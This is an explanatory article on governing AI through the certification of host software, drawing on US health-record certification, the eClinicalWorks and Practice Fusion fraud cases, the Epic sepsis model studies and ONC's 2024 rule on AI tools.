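# Regulating AI through the certification of host software rather than the model itself

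## What it means to regulate the host instead of the model

An AI model is a trained system that turns an input into a prediction, a piece of text or an action. Most people encounter models through host software, the product or platform that offers the model to them, such as a hospital's record system, a phone app or a cloud service. A government that wants to control what models do can write rules for the companies that train them. It can also write rules for the host software and rely on those to control the models indirectly. Host rules often work through certification, in which an authorised body formally confirms that a product meets a list of criteria.

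For example, a hospital's record system might warn nurses of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system collects the patient's temperature, heart rate and laboratory results and passes them to a model, which returns a risk score. If the score crosses a threshold, the nurse sees a warning. Five parties control different parts of what appears to the nurse as one product.

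| Layer | Who controls it | What that party can see |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that trained it | Training data, test results and version history, but little of how a given hospital uses the score |
| Host | The record system's vendor | The readings that go in, the score that comes out and the design of the warning, but often not how the model was built |
| Cloud service | The company that owns the servers | The customer's account, its bills and the computing power it uses |
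| Hospital | Its managers and IT staff | Its own patients and their outcomes, local settings, and whatever documents the vendor hands over |
| Clinician | The nurse or doctor | The patient and the warning |

Some record vendors train their own models, so one company fills the first two rows. Other products involve more organisations. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One company trains a general language model, the app's developer trains it further, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data for that second step, which makes four organisations, not counting the cloud service.

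Cloud companies have a limited but useful view of their customers' AI work. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers can tell whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much computing power the job uses, from information they mostly already have. To learn finer details, such as what data went into training, providers would need access to the customer's code and data. A cloud company that also offers ready-made models to its customers is itself a host.

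### What a certificate rests on

The vocabulary of certification comes from conformity assessment, the field concerned with showing that a product meets specified requirements. NIST, the US standards agency, classifies participants by their interest in the sale. The first party makes or sells the product, the second party buys or uses it, and a third party has no interest in the sale, though NIST adds that it does have a financial interest in the assessment. In strict usage, only a third party can certify. Standards Portal, a reference website on standards, lists the manufacturer's own statement separately, as a "supplier's declaration of conformity".

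A government certificate may rest on a laboratory test for some criteria and on the maker's word for others, so its worth depends on the evidence behind each criterion. The strongest evidence is an independent test. For a sepsis warning, a laboratory could run the software on the records of past patients and count the real cases it caught and the false alarms it raised. Document review is weaker, because an assessor judges whether the maker's validation study and risk analysis are complete and plausible, perhaps without running the software. Self-declaration is the weakest, because the certifying body accepts the maker's statement that its product meets the criterion without a test. US health IT rules call this "attestation", but NIST uses that word for any formal statement that a product has met its requirements, including one from an independent certifier.

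Strong evidence about host software may not show whether the model inside it works. A laboratory might confirm that a health record system displays an information page beside every sepsis warning without ever measuring whether the warnings are right. The US certification programme for health records makes this distinction explicit. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (Marchesini, Everson and Smith, 2023), a presentation of proposed rules by ONC, explains that the programme certifies the software supporting a decision aid but not the decision aid itself. ONC is the health department office that runs the programme.

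Evidence also goes out of date. NIST treats surveillance, meaning checks after the certificate has been issued, as a separate stage of assessment, and sums up its purpose with the question "What about assurances next week?" Unlike a steel beam, for which the answer rarely changes, a model can change from one week to the next.

A public certificate is only one way to govern a model through its host. It is based on law, its criteria are public, and a vendor that loses it may also lose its place in a public programme. In an app store's review, a private operator writes the rules, decides which apps to list, and can revise both when it likes. A contract term, such as a cloud provider's acceptable use policy, generally involves no inspection beforehand. The customer promises not to do certain things, and the provider may suspend the account if it finds that the customer has broken that promise.

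Public and private regulation are less distinct than those descriptions suggest. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes public regulation that works through private contracts. Firms must include a right to inspect third parties in their contracts, and must pressure or punish those they find in violation. Van Loo thinks this could help regulators who lack resources, but warns that badly designed duties could give firms broad, unaccountable authority.

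### Why regulators choose the host

Regulators usually turn to intermediaries because the people they would rather reach are hard to find or punish. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes how this happened on the internet, where individuals could do substantial harm at a distance without being readily identified, so lawmakers turned to the companies that carried, hosted or indexed the material. The method is also used outside the internet and predates it. Heim and colleagues, in their case for using cloud providers as intermediaries, point out that airlines must verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in specified cases, and that banks must keep records, check identities and act against illicit flows of money.

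A record vendor has much the same attractions for a regulator. It is easy to identify and locate, and it has long contracts with hospitals. It also controls access, since a nurse working in the record system sees a sepsis model's warning only if that system displays it. The legal mechanism may already exist too. In the United States, Marchesini and colleagues noted, the payment policy of the agency that runs Medicare refers to ONC's definition of a basic record system, which includes decision support. A regulator who adds an AI criterion to such a definition gains financial leverage without having to create a new payment policy.

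Regulators also like hosts because they are few compared with the hospitals, clinics and individual users they serve, but model developers are few as well, which weakens the argument. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to chart ties between companies in the AI industry. Among the 1,204 companies with ties that concerned models, the best-connected tenth accounted for about 85% of the activity. The paper also measures concentration by adding up the squares of each company's share of the ties, as competition authorities do with market shares. The result for models was what 28 equally connected companies would produce. These figures count reported relationships, not revenue, and the search began from 36 large model providers, so they are weak evidence about small developers of hospital software. Still, a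 regulator who wanted a short list of companies to supervise could draw one up from the developers. The better reasons for choosing the host are that it controls access and that existing law already applies to it.

### What the host may lack

A host may not know much about the model it offers. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what a company can see of its supply chain its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly and may know the firms they deal with, but it can lose sight of the chain beyond that. Customers who build a model into their products typically cannot inspect it and often have little information about how its developer trained and tested it. The developer, in turn, may not know where its customers use the model or for what. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that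 in many cases nobody knows enough about both the model's development and its use to assess the risks reliably.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes some of the missing information about risks to commercial confidentiality, but adds that a risk may come from the interaction of several firms' technologies and stay hidden until someone uses the finished system. For example, each company in a language model's supply chain can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that later companies and users often cannot see. *Position is Power* (2025) argues that if the model starts treating some groups worse than others, a company cannot determine whether the cause is its own instructions, another company's, or the combination.

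A company can know about a model without having power over it. Hopkins and colleagues define "dispersed control" as a situation in which an upstream company changes its component and the downstream company cannot restore the earlier behaviour by changing its own. A record vendor in that position can switch the sepsis warning off or look for another supplier, but it cannot repair the model. Small customers also have little bargaining power because, as Cobbe and colleagues observe, the large AI services typically offer their contracts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

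Making such a company responsible anyway can backfire. A draft of the EU's AI Act would have made customers answerable for the underlying system if they used an AI service for a purpose the provider had not intended. Cobbe and colleagues warned that these customers, unable to meet duties about training and testing, might pretend to meet them, and that self-assessment would make this easy. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. This is a sensible principle, but it requires a regulator to establish those facts about each party, and a certificate for the host alone does not provide them.

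### Kraakman's conditions

Lawyers met a version of this problem long before AI, in asking when an accountant should pay for a client's fraud. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, gave the name "gatekeeper liability" to liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. He set four conditions for using it, which Zittrain quotes in full. In plain words they are:

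1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties a state can realistically impose on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer might go.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also took into account the harm to innocent third parties. A record vendor that blocks every outside model to protect itself also blocks the good ones, and patients bear some of the loss.

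Kraakman's conditions need some adjustment for AI because they assume a wrongdoer, and a sepsis model can miss a dying patient without anyone breaking a rule. The nearest equivalents to a wrongdoer are a developer who supplies a model that falls short of a legal standard and a customer who uses a model for a forbidden purpose. With that adjustment, the conditions are a fair test of host rules. The third is the most demanding because it covers whether the host can control the model, whether it is willing to, and how likely a hospital is to bypass the host by opening the same model in a web browser. The fourth depends on what the host can observe.

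Kraakman distinguished three kinds of gatekeeper by what the law expects them to do. Whistleblowers alert the authorities, bouncers turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones monitor and influence a client through a long and close relationship. An app store that checks each submission is mostly a bouncer. A model that keeps changing after approval seems to need a chaperone, which costs more and requires a much closer view of the developer's work.

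Experience with accountants, banks and law firms gives some reason for caution about the word "will" in the third condition. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists the known flaws: gatekeepers may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongs, they depend financially on the clients they monitor, and when several work on one transaction, there can be gaps between their checks. The layers of the sepsis warning could produce such gaps if the vendor, cloud company and hospital each assume that another has checked the model. Gatekeepers may also have reason not to look closely. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a review of the related law on employers' liability for their employees, reports the legal scholar Arlen's argument that a firm may monitor too little if what it learns can be used against it. A vendor that tests a model and finds a fault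 could face this problem, because the test creates a record of what the vendor knew.

Tuch adds that gatekeeper liability is worth having only if combining it with direct liability for the wrongdoer deters wrongdoing at a lower cost than the alternatives. For AI, the obvious alternative is to regulate the developer.

### Three ways the model can change

A host might satisfy all four conditions when it is certified, then fail them a month later because the model behind it has changed, and still keep its certificate.

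A model swap replaces or updates the model behind a product without changing the product's name or interface. For example, a medical records vendor might install a new sepsis model in a routine update, and nurses would see the same warning in the same place on the screen.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data, which changes its behaviour. For example, after a hospital group fine-tunes the sepsis model on its own patients' records, the same readings produce a different score.

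In a remote call, the host uses a programming interface, or API, to reach a model that runs on another company's servers. For example, the record system sends a patient's readings to the developer's servers and displays the score that comes back.

Marchesini and colleagues called a record system a "container" if it runs the model itself, and a "door" if it launches an outside model or delivers its results. The vendor of a container at least holds a copy of the model and can compare it with last month's. When the system is a door to a model that runs remotely, the model's developer can replace or fine-tune it overnight without changing the host's software.

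## What certification of health records caught and missed before the AI rules

ONC launched its certification programme for health record software in 2010, fourteen years before it adopted rules on AI tools. Most of the software it certified in those years was much simpler than a learned model. Two federal fraud cases and a study of developers' own test reports give some idea of how well certification controlled that software.

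### How a product gets its certificate

ONC writes the certification criteria, and other organisations test and certify the products. According to ONC's overview of the programme (2024), a developer first takes its product to a NIST-accredited laboratory, which tests it using procedures ONC has approved. An accredited certifying body authorised by ONC then decides from the laboratory's results whether to issue the certificate. An earlier ONC description says one organisation may do both jobs if it keeps a firewall between them. ONC lists certified products on a public website, where a hospital can look up the criteria a product has met and any compliance action against it.

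In 2024, before ONC cut the programme back in 2026, certifying bodies also had to check products after certification, some at random and some because of complaints. They could suspend or withdraw a certificate if the developer did not fix a fault they found. A developer that lost a certificate for failing a criterion could not certify any of its other products until it had corrected the failure. ONC could also review a product itself if it reasonably believed that the product might present a serious risk to public health or safety. However, ONC warned in the same overview that surveillance had not reached every certified product, and it asked users to report problems.

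### Why a voluntary programme covers nearly every hospital

Vendors can sell record software without a certificate, but their customers have financial reasons to choose certified software. A 2009 Act of Congress offered doctors and hospitals incentive payments for using certified systems. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, now pays many of them less if they don't use one.

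*Calendar Year 2026 Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program Guide for Eligible Hospitals* (2026), published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists the current penalties for hospitals. A hospital that fails to show "meaningful use" of certified software loses three-quarters of a later year's increase in its Medicare rates. If rates were due to rise by 3%, its rates would rise by only 0.75%. For critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, CMS lowers payment from 101% to 100% of reasonable costs. Every hospital has to enter an identification number that it generates on ONC's list of certified products, so it cannot simply assert that its software is good enough.

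According to CMS's *2026 MIPS Promoting Interoperability Quick Start Guide*, the category that requires certified software usually makes up 25 of the 100 points in a clinician's score, and a score below 75 brings a pay cut. A clinician who gets nothing in that category would need full marks in every other category to avoid the cut. CMS exempts small practices automatically and lets other clinicians apply for an exception if their software loses its certificate. Without that exception, a regulator that punished a vendor would also cut the pay of clinicians who had done nothing wrong.

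By 2021, 96% of non-federal acute care hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had a certified electronic record system, according to ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records*. In 2011, 28% of hospitals and 34% of physicians had any electronic record system. The 2026 edition of *National Trends* reports over 99% and 91% for 2024, but it also gives higher figures for some earlier years, so the two editions can't be combined into a single trend.

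The payments probably explain much of the growth. Hospital adoption was rising slowly before the programme certified its first product in late 2010, from 9% in 2008 to 16% in 2010. It then reached 44% in 2012 and 76% in 2014. National figures cannot separate the effect of the payments from that of cheaper or better software. Still, few vendors could expect a hospital to accept lower Medicare rates in order to buy their product, so ONC's criteria had considerable force even though certification was voluntary.

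### eClinicalWorks and the sixteen drug codes

In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest US vendors of electronic health records, and several of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a lawsuit over how the company had obtained its certificate. One criterion required software to be able to retrieve any code from a complete database of standardised drug codes, which let different systems identify the same drug in the same way. The certification test called for only sixteen codes. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company typed those sixteen directly into its software, which then passed without the capability the test was meant to measure.

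A company could do this only if it knew in advance which codes the laboratory would ask for. Those codes are hard to keep secret in an open programme, because ONC invites public comment on its draft test methods, including the test data, and developers need to know what they are supposed to build. A laboratory could make cheating harder by drawing codes at random from the full database on the day of the test. Certifiers of AI would face the same problem if a vendor could obtain the patient records that a laboratory used to test sepsis models, because the vendor could train its model on them.

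The department also alleged that the software did not accurately log users' actions, and that in some situations it did not reliably record orders for diagnostic imaging or check for drug interactions. Customers could not move their data to another vendor's system as the criteria required. A separate allegation was that the company had paid kickbacks to customers who promoted its product. The settlement resolved all these claims without a finding of liability.

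According to the department, the company deceived the certifying body, among others. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City's government, sued under a law that lets private individuals bring fraud claims on the government's behalf, and he received about $30 million of the settlement. Healthcare Dive dates his complaint to 2015 and quotes Colette Matzzie, a whistleblower lawyer, who called the case the first in which the government had held a record vendor accountable for failing federal standards. The programme was seven years old when the case was settled.

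In the settlement, eClinicalWorks accepted five years of much closer supervision than certification had provided. It had to hire an independent organisation to assess its software quality controls and report to the government every six months. It also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems and keep a full list of them on its customer portal.

### What developers report from real use

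Even an honest laboratory test covers one version of a product on one occasion. The federal 21st Century Cures Act led ONC to also require Real World Testing. Each year, developers must test how their certified products exchange data in the kinds of settings where customers use them, such as hospitals or clinics, and publish a plan and the results.

Handley, Farlese and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningfully meeting the interoperability mandate*, examined the results that eight developers had published for 2022 and 2023 on a single criterion, the ability to send, receive, check and display the summaries that accompany a patient from one provider to another. The eight were the five vendors with the largest share of the hospital market and the five with the largest share of the market for doctors' offices, with some on both lists. Three researchers read each report independently and settled their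 disagreements by discussion. They recorded whether the company had reported anything relevant and whether a reader could use it to judge how often exchanges succeeded, which requires the number of successes or failures and the total number of attempts.

In 2022, six of the eight companies reported on sending summaries and seven on receiving them. Only two reported on checking whether a summary was valid, and one on displaying it. Many of the figures were only totals. eClinicalWorks, for instance, reported how many messages its customers had sent and received, which shows that the function was in use but not how often it failed. Handley and colleagues judged that none of the eight companies had reported meaningful results in either year.

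That verdict is somewhat harsh. MEDITECH published success rates, and athenahealth counted both successful and failed transmissions, so a reader could calculate one. The researchers still classed both companies' results as not meaningful. The study also covers only one criterion and only large vendors. But its account of the checking process does not depend on how strictly the researchers marked the reports. ONC let developers choose their own methods and measures, and certifying bodies carried out only a "completeness review", confirming that the plans and results were there and publicly available. They did not assess whether the results were informative, so a developer could meet the requirement with an accurate number that showed little about how well the product worked.

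Handley and colleagues suggest that certifying bodies have not been more demanding because they have lacked resources for surveillance and because the developers they oversee are also their customers. The researchers propose that an independent organisation inspect products in use, and that ONC prescribe specific measures so that readers can compare vendors.

### Practice Fusion and the paid alert

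Practice Fusion gave its record system to doctors for free and earned part of its income from drug companies, which paid it to create alerts. Tens of thousands of healthcare providers used the system. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. It also accepted as true the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), admitting that it had solicited payment from an opioid maker for an alert intended to increase prescriptions of the maker's extended-release opioids. Prosecutors did not name the maker, but Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020), citing Reuters, identified it as Purdue Pharma.

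Practice Fusion's staff estimated that the alert would bring the drug maker 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. One employee told colleagues to leave the estimate out of the written proposal and talk the client through it instead. The drug maker agreed to pay about $960,000, and the money came from its marketing department.

The software first prompted doctors to record a pain score from zero to ten. If a patient had two scores of four or more within three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain, a second alert suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain. A third told the doctor to make a follow-up plan and offered a menu of treatments. The menu put opioids, including extended-release ones, on an equal footing with physical therapy and non-opioid painkillers. The drug maker's marketers had asked for extended-release opioids to be included. Practice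 Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience in treating pain, approved the change.

While the two companies were designing the alert, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. It advised doctors to start with immediate-release opioids, and to consider extended-release ones only for severe, continuous pain in patients who had already taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week. Staff at both companies read the guideline and left its recommendations out of the alert. Five months after the alert launched in July 2016, Practice Fusion's own analysis found that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain, the worst result of the five types of drug it compared. The alert ran until the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times in total.

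Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The formal charge, the Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), attributed tens of thousands of additional prescriptions to the alerts. Prosecutors based that estimate on the difference in prescribing rates and did not explain how similar the two groups of providers were. Doctors who treat more patients in pain would see more of these alerts and might prescribe more opioids even without the alerts. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although both companies clearly expected one.

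None of this seems to have breached a certification criterion. Record software had to include decision support features, as RACmonitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company* noted, and Practice Fusion's software had them. The government accused the company of obtaining certificates by deceit, but over other functions. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, several versions of the software could not export a standardised set of patient summaries, and it did not use the standard vocabularies that the criteria required. If a criterion had governed what an alert could recommend, the department would have had an obvious further allegation. Practice Fusion admitted knowing that its alert programmes had to follow any applicable medical guidelines, but the department did not present that duty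 as a condition of certification.

A certificate for decision support shows that the software can put an alert in front of a doctor at the right moment, but not that the alert's advice is sound. Practice Fusion's alert function worked, which was why a drug maker would pay for it. Bloomberg Law's headline called the alert AI, but it followed simple, fixed thresholds, and a doctor who compared the menu with the guideline could have seen the conflict in a few minutes. Finding the faults of a sepsis model requires a test on past patients' records, because nobody can find them by reading the model's warning.

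The case also bears on Kraakman's condition that a gatekeeper be both able and willing to stop misconduct. Practice Fusion built the alert and decided when it appeared, so it had all the control a regulator could want a host to have, but it used that control to sell access to doctors.

### Whether certification made the punishments possible

Defenders of the programme can reply that certification gave the government its legal grounds for punishing both companies, and for eClinicalWorks this is largely right. The False Claims Act allows the government to recover money from a company that causes others to submit false claims for federal funds. Doctors had claimed incentive payments for using certified software, so if the vendor had obtained its certificate by deceit, the doctors' claims were false even if they knew nothing about the deceit. Without the certificate and the payments tied to it,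 the missing drug codes might have remained a dispute between a vendor and its customers. Instead, the company and three of its founders became jointly liable for almost $155 million.

The same reasoning supported the claims about Practice Fusion's export function. The department alleged that the function did not meet the criterion when the company obtained its certificate, and that the company later disabled access to it, so doctors had to ask Practice Fusion for their patients' data. A vendor that removes a certified function and keeps the certificate creates much the same problem as one that swaps the model behind a certified product.

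For the opioid alert, by contrast, prosecutors relied on the Anti-Kickback Statute, which forbids taking payment in return for recommending or arranging purchases that federal health programmes fund. That law would have applied even if Practice Fusion had never sought a certificate. The whole criminal penalty, a little over $26 million, was based on that law. The civil settlements, about $118.6 million, covered both the kickbacks and the false certification, and the department did not say how much was for each.

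Legal grounds are also of little use until someone discovers the conduct. An outsider exposed eClinicalWorks. In its agreement with Practice Fusion, the Department of Justice recorded that the company had not disclosed the opioid deal even after prosecutors issued legal process and asked for documents about the drug maker.

Both laws depend on wrongdoing, a false statement in one case and a corrupt payment in the other. Neither would apply to a vendor that installed a sepsis model that misses a third of cases, if the vendor had told its certifying body the truth about every criterion and taken no corrupt payments. Patients might still come to more harm from that model than they did from the missing drug codes.

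Practice Fusion eventually reached an agreement with prosecutors that required an independent organisation to review the content of any sponsored alert and approve it before the company could switch it on. The requirement applied only to Practice Fusion and only to sponsored alerts.

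## The US rule on AI tools inside certified health records, 2024 to 2026

While federal prosecutors were investigating Practice Fusion, hospitals were adopting alerts whose logic was much harder to check. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large vendor of hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals began using it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Epic developed and validated the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but the model was proprietary and researchers complained that it was opaque.

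In 2021 a University of Michigan team that included Wong published an independent test of the model, using the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. According to a summary from NHLBI, the federal institute for heart, lung and blood research, 2,552 of those stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays. These figures imply that only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

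The team also calculated the model's AUC, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In the Michigan study the model scored 0.63, which the team called "substantially worse" than the figure Epic had reported.

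Epic may not have miscalculated, because it and the study defined the onset of sepsis differently, a researcher on the study explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He considered Epic's definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. A vendor and a hospital can apparently both report honest figures for the same model and still disagree about whether it works.

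The model's inputs may also have been a problem. Wong and colleagues note that version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so an alert based on the order may add little to what they know. Several teams found that the model performed poorly, including Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), who tested it in two county emergency departments for *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. But results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites published AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

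Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Version 1 had fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, while version 2 combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Epic also switched to a standard clinical definition of sepsis. When Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, version 2 had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 and version 1 had 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site, but with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours.

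All four health systems had used version 1 for their alerts. When version 2 arrived, they replaced the model that triggered the alerts and kept the rest of their procedures the same, and the swap was beneficial. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals on version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still on version 1.

### What ONC required

ONC adopted its rule on AI tools in certified health records in January 2024 and repealed it in October 2026. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2024), usually called HTI-1, replaced the certification programme's old decision support criterion with a new one, 170.315(b)(11). From January 1, 2025, software had to meet the new criterion to count as a basic record system, the definition Medicare's payment policy relies on.

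The new requirements applied mainly to what this account calls predictive tools. The final rule defined these as technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A sepsis model trained on past patients' records would count, and so would a language model that drafts clinical notes. A body mass index calculator or a severity score agreed by a panel of experts would not, because neither is trained on data. Practice Fusion's opioid alert, which followed fixed thresholds, would probably have fallen under a shorter list of requirements for rules-based advice.

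Some commenters wanted ONC to leave language models out of the definition, partly because they feared the rule would reach developers of general-purpose AI. ONC refused, and rejected the idea that language models are complete "black boxes" about which a vendor can say nothing useful. It also refused to limit the definition to clinical decisions, citing evidence that models for scheduling appointments had harmed patients.

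The rule required 31 items of information, which ONC called source attributes, for each predictive tool a vendor supplied. Together, these items form what AI developers often call a model card. ONC (2024) sorted them into nine groups in a guide for developers.

| Group | Items | Examples | Items a vendor could mark as unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool, who funded it, what its output means | None |
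| Purpose | 4 | Intended patients and users, whether it informs or replaces a clinician's decision | None |
| Cautions | 2 | Known risks, situations in which not to use it | None |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Which patients the training data included, whether race or date of birth is an input | None |
| Fairness process | 2 | What the developer did to reduce bias | None |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, and where | All 4 |
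| Performance | 5 | Accuracy on the developer's data and on outside data, effect on deaths or length of stay | 3 |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How often someone checks accuracy, accuracy at the hospital itself | 2 |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool or corrects its performance | Both |

A vendor could mark 11 of the 31 items as unavailable, including those most relevant to a hospital worried by the Michigan study. A vendor did not have to commission an outside test, but if it learned of one, ONC expected it to add the results. On that reading, the Michigan findings belonged on the card for version 1 of Epic's model, which many hospitals were still using when the duty took effect.

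ONC did not prescribe a measure of accuracy or fairness, or set a minimum score. When it proposed the rule, it said that doing so would be premature because researchers and companies had not agreed on how to evaluate such tools. That was a fair description of the field, but the rule did not settle the dispute over Epic's figures, since a developer could have completed the card with an AUC based on either billing codes or clinical signs.

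Some commenters told ONC that the proposal was too weak because it did not require developers to test their tools on different groups of patients. Others thought that regulating AI was premature, or that ONC had no authority over uncertified software connected to a record system. ONC replied in the final rule that Congress had included decision support in its definition of a qualified record system without specific limits, and had expected the criteria to change with the technology.

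### Who could read and change the model card

The certified software had to let a "limited set of identified users" open the card, edit it and add new items. The hospital chose these users, according to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024). A hospital could give access to every nurse or only to a few administrators, so a nurse who received a sepsis warning might not have been able to see the card for the tool that produced it. ONC also let vendors and their customers decide the card's layout.

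Editing the card was useful because a hospital might know more than the vendor about how a model performed on the hospital's patients. ONC gave the example of a hospital that retested a model after three months of use without telling the vendor. The hospital could replace the old result on its card with the new one. The vendor was not responsible for the accuracy of what its customers wrote.

The final rule stated explicitly that no one at the hospital had to read the card, though it noted that some users might have duties under anti-discrimination law. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, an article on law and policy, concludes that the burden of evaluating the information ultimately falls on healthcare providers. A large teaching hospital may employ people who can judge whether a training set resembles its own patients, but a small rural hospital that receives the same 31 items from the vendor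 may have no one who can.

### Risk management and public summaries

Vendors also had to manage the risks of every predictive tool they supplied. They had to analyse each tool's validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, then reduce the risks they found. They also had to set policies for how they acquired, managed and used data. ONC did not require any particular method, and it let vendors examine some tools more rigorously than others.

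The model cards were for customers, but each vendor had to publish a summary of its risk management on a web page that anyone could open without registering. The vendor's certifying body had to review the summary before issuing the certificate. Vendors could leave out their code and the details of how they had tuned a model. ONC had proposed requiring them to keep detailed documentation of their risk management as well, but dropped this from the final rule.

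In Drummond Group's *DSI HTI 1 Market Survey Report* (2024), 57% of the health software developers surveyed expected meeting the criterion to be very or extremely challenging, and 69% expected this of the risk management programme. Drummond surveyed them a few months before the deadline and offered the results to developers as a benchmark for their own preparations, so the answers record expectations rather than measured costs.

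From January 1, 2025, vendors had to review the cards, risk practices and public summaries on an ongoing basis and update them "as necessary". ONC had proposed a review at least once a year, but the final wording set no interval. The duty to update was the rule's main way of dealing with model swaps. If a vendor replaced its sepsis model, the old card would no longer be accurate, and the vendor would have to correct it. The rule did not require the vendor to tell the hospital before the change or to have anyone test the new model.

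### Certification without a test

The programme still certified only the host software under the new criterion. In its guide, ONC described the requirements as "not aimed at approving or guaranteeing the quality" of predictive tools. A separate agency, the FDA, reviews some of these tools as medical devices.

Vendors obtained the certificate by self-declaration even for the software around the tool, although the certifying body could ask for supporting documents. ONC stated that there was no test tool, test procedure or requirement for testing, so vendors did not face even a short test like the one with sixteen drug codes that eClinicalWorks had to pass.

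Some checks did accompany the criterion. Developers had to test whether people could use the new features, such as the screens for editing a card, and publish the results. The final rule also extended annual Real World Testing to the new criterion, so developers had to cover predictive tools in it. But the usability test covered only the host software, and certifying bodies checked Real World Testing reports only for completeness.

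The developer also decided whether the rule applied to a given feature. In its online guidance on the criterion, ONC offered examples but said that it did not assess whether particular models met the definition of a predictive tool. If a developer wrongly concluded that its new AI feature was outside the definition, that feature would have no card and no risk analysis, and a certifying body that only checked the documents it received would have had little reason to notice.

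This arrangement was cheap and let ONC cover thousands of possible uses without writing a test for each. A vendor that made a false declaration risked a fraud claim like the one eClinicalWorks had faced, but a vague or unhelpful card is not necessarily false.

### The "supplied by" test

ONC first proposed a much wider duty, under which a vendor would have been responsible for any predictive tool that its software "enables or interfaces with", whether the software ran the model or only displayed the results of an outside one. Vendors objected that they could not know when a hospital had connected an outside tool, and that they often had no contract with the company that made it. A vendor might truthfully declare that its software worked with no predictive tools, then find months later that a single customer had connected one.

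In the final rule, ONC accepted this objection and limited the duty to predictive tools "supplied by" the vendor as part of its certified software. A vendor supplied a tool if it took on "stewardship and accountability" for the tool and explicitly offered customers the ability to use it, regardless of who had built the model. The duty therefore covered another company's language model if the vendor included it in what it offered to hospitals. A tool built by the vendor's subsidiary counted as the vendor's own.

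A vendor was not responsible for a tool that a hospital had built itself or bought elsewhere, even if the tool used data from the vendor's record system and displayed its results to nurses there. The vendor only had to provide a way to activate the tool and a blank card for the hospital to fill in.

The narrower test came closer to meeting Kraakman's condition on the cost of detection, because a vendor can hardly monitor models it does not know its customers are using. But the test depended on commercial relationships rather than the danger to patients. ONC had refused to narrow its definition of a predictive tool by level of risk or by developer, so a badly built sepsis model from an outside firm still counted as a predictive tool, but the rule obliged no one to describe it.

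The phrase "as part of" left another gap. ONC said that a vendor had to provide a card for any predictive tool it supplied within a listed product certified to the new criterion. The same vendor could apparently sell a model as a separate, uncertified product without providing one.

### One sepsis alert, four sources

The consequences are easiest to see in a single hospital, where the same sepsis warning appears in the same place on the nurse's screen but the model behind it comes from four sources.

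| Source of the model | Who had to fill in the card | Who had to manage the risks and publish a summary |
|---|---|---|
| The record vendor ships its own model | The vendor | The vendor |
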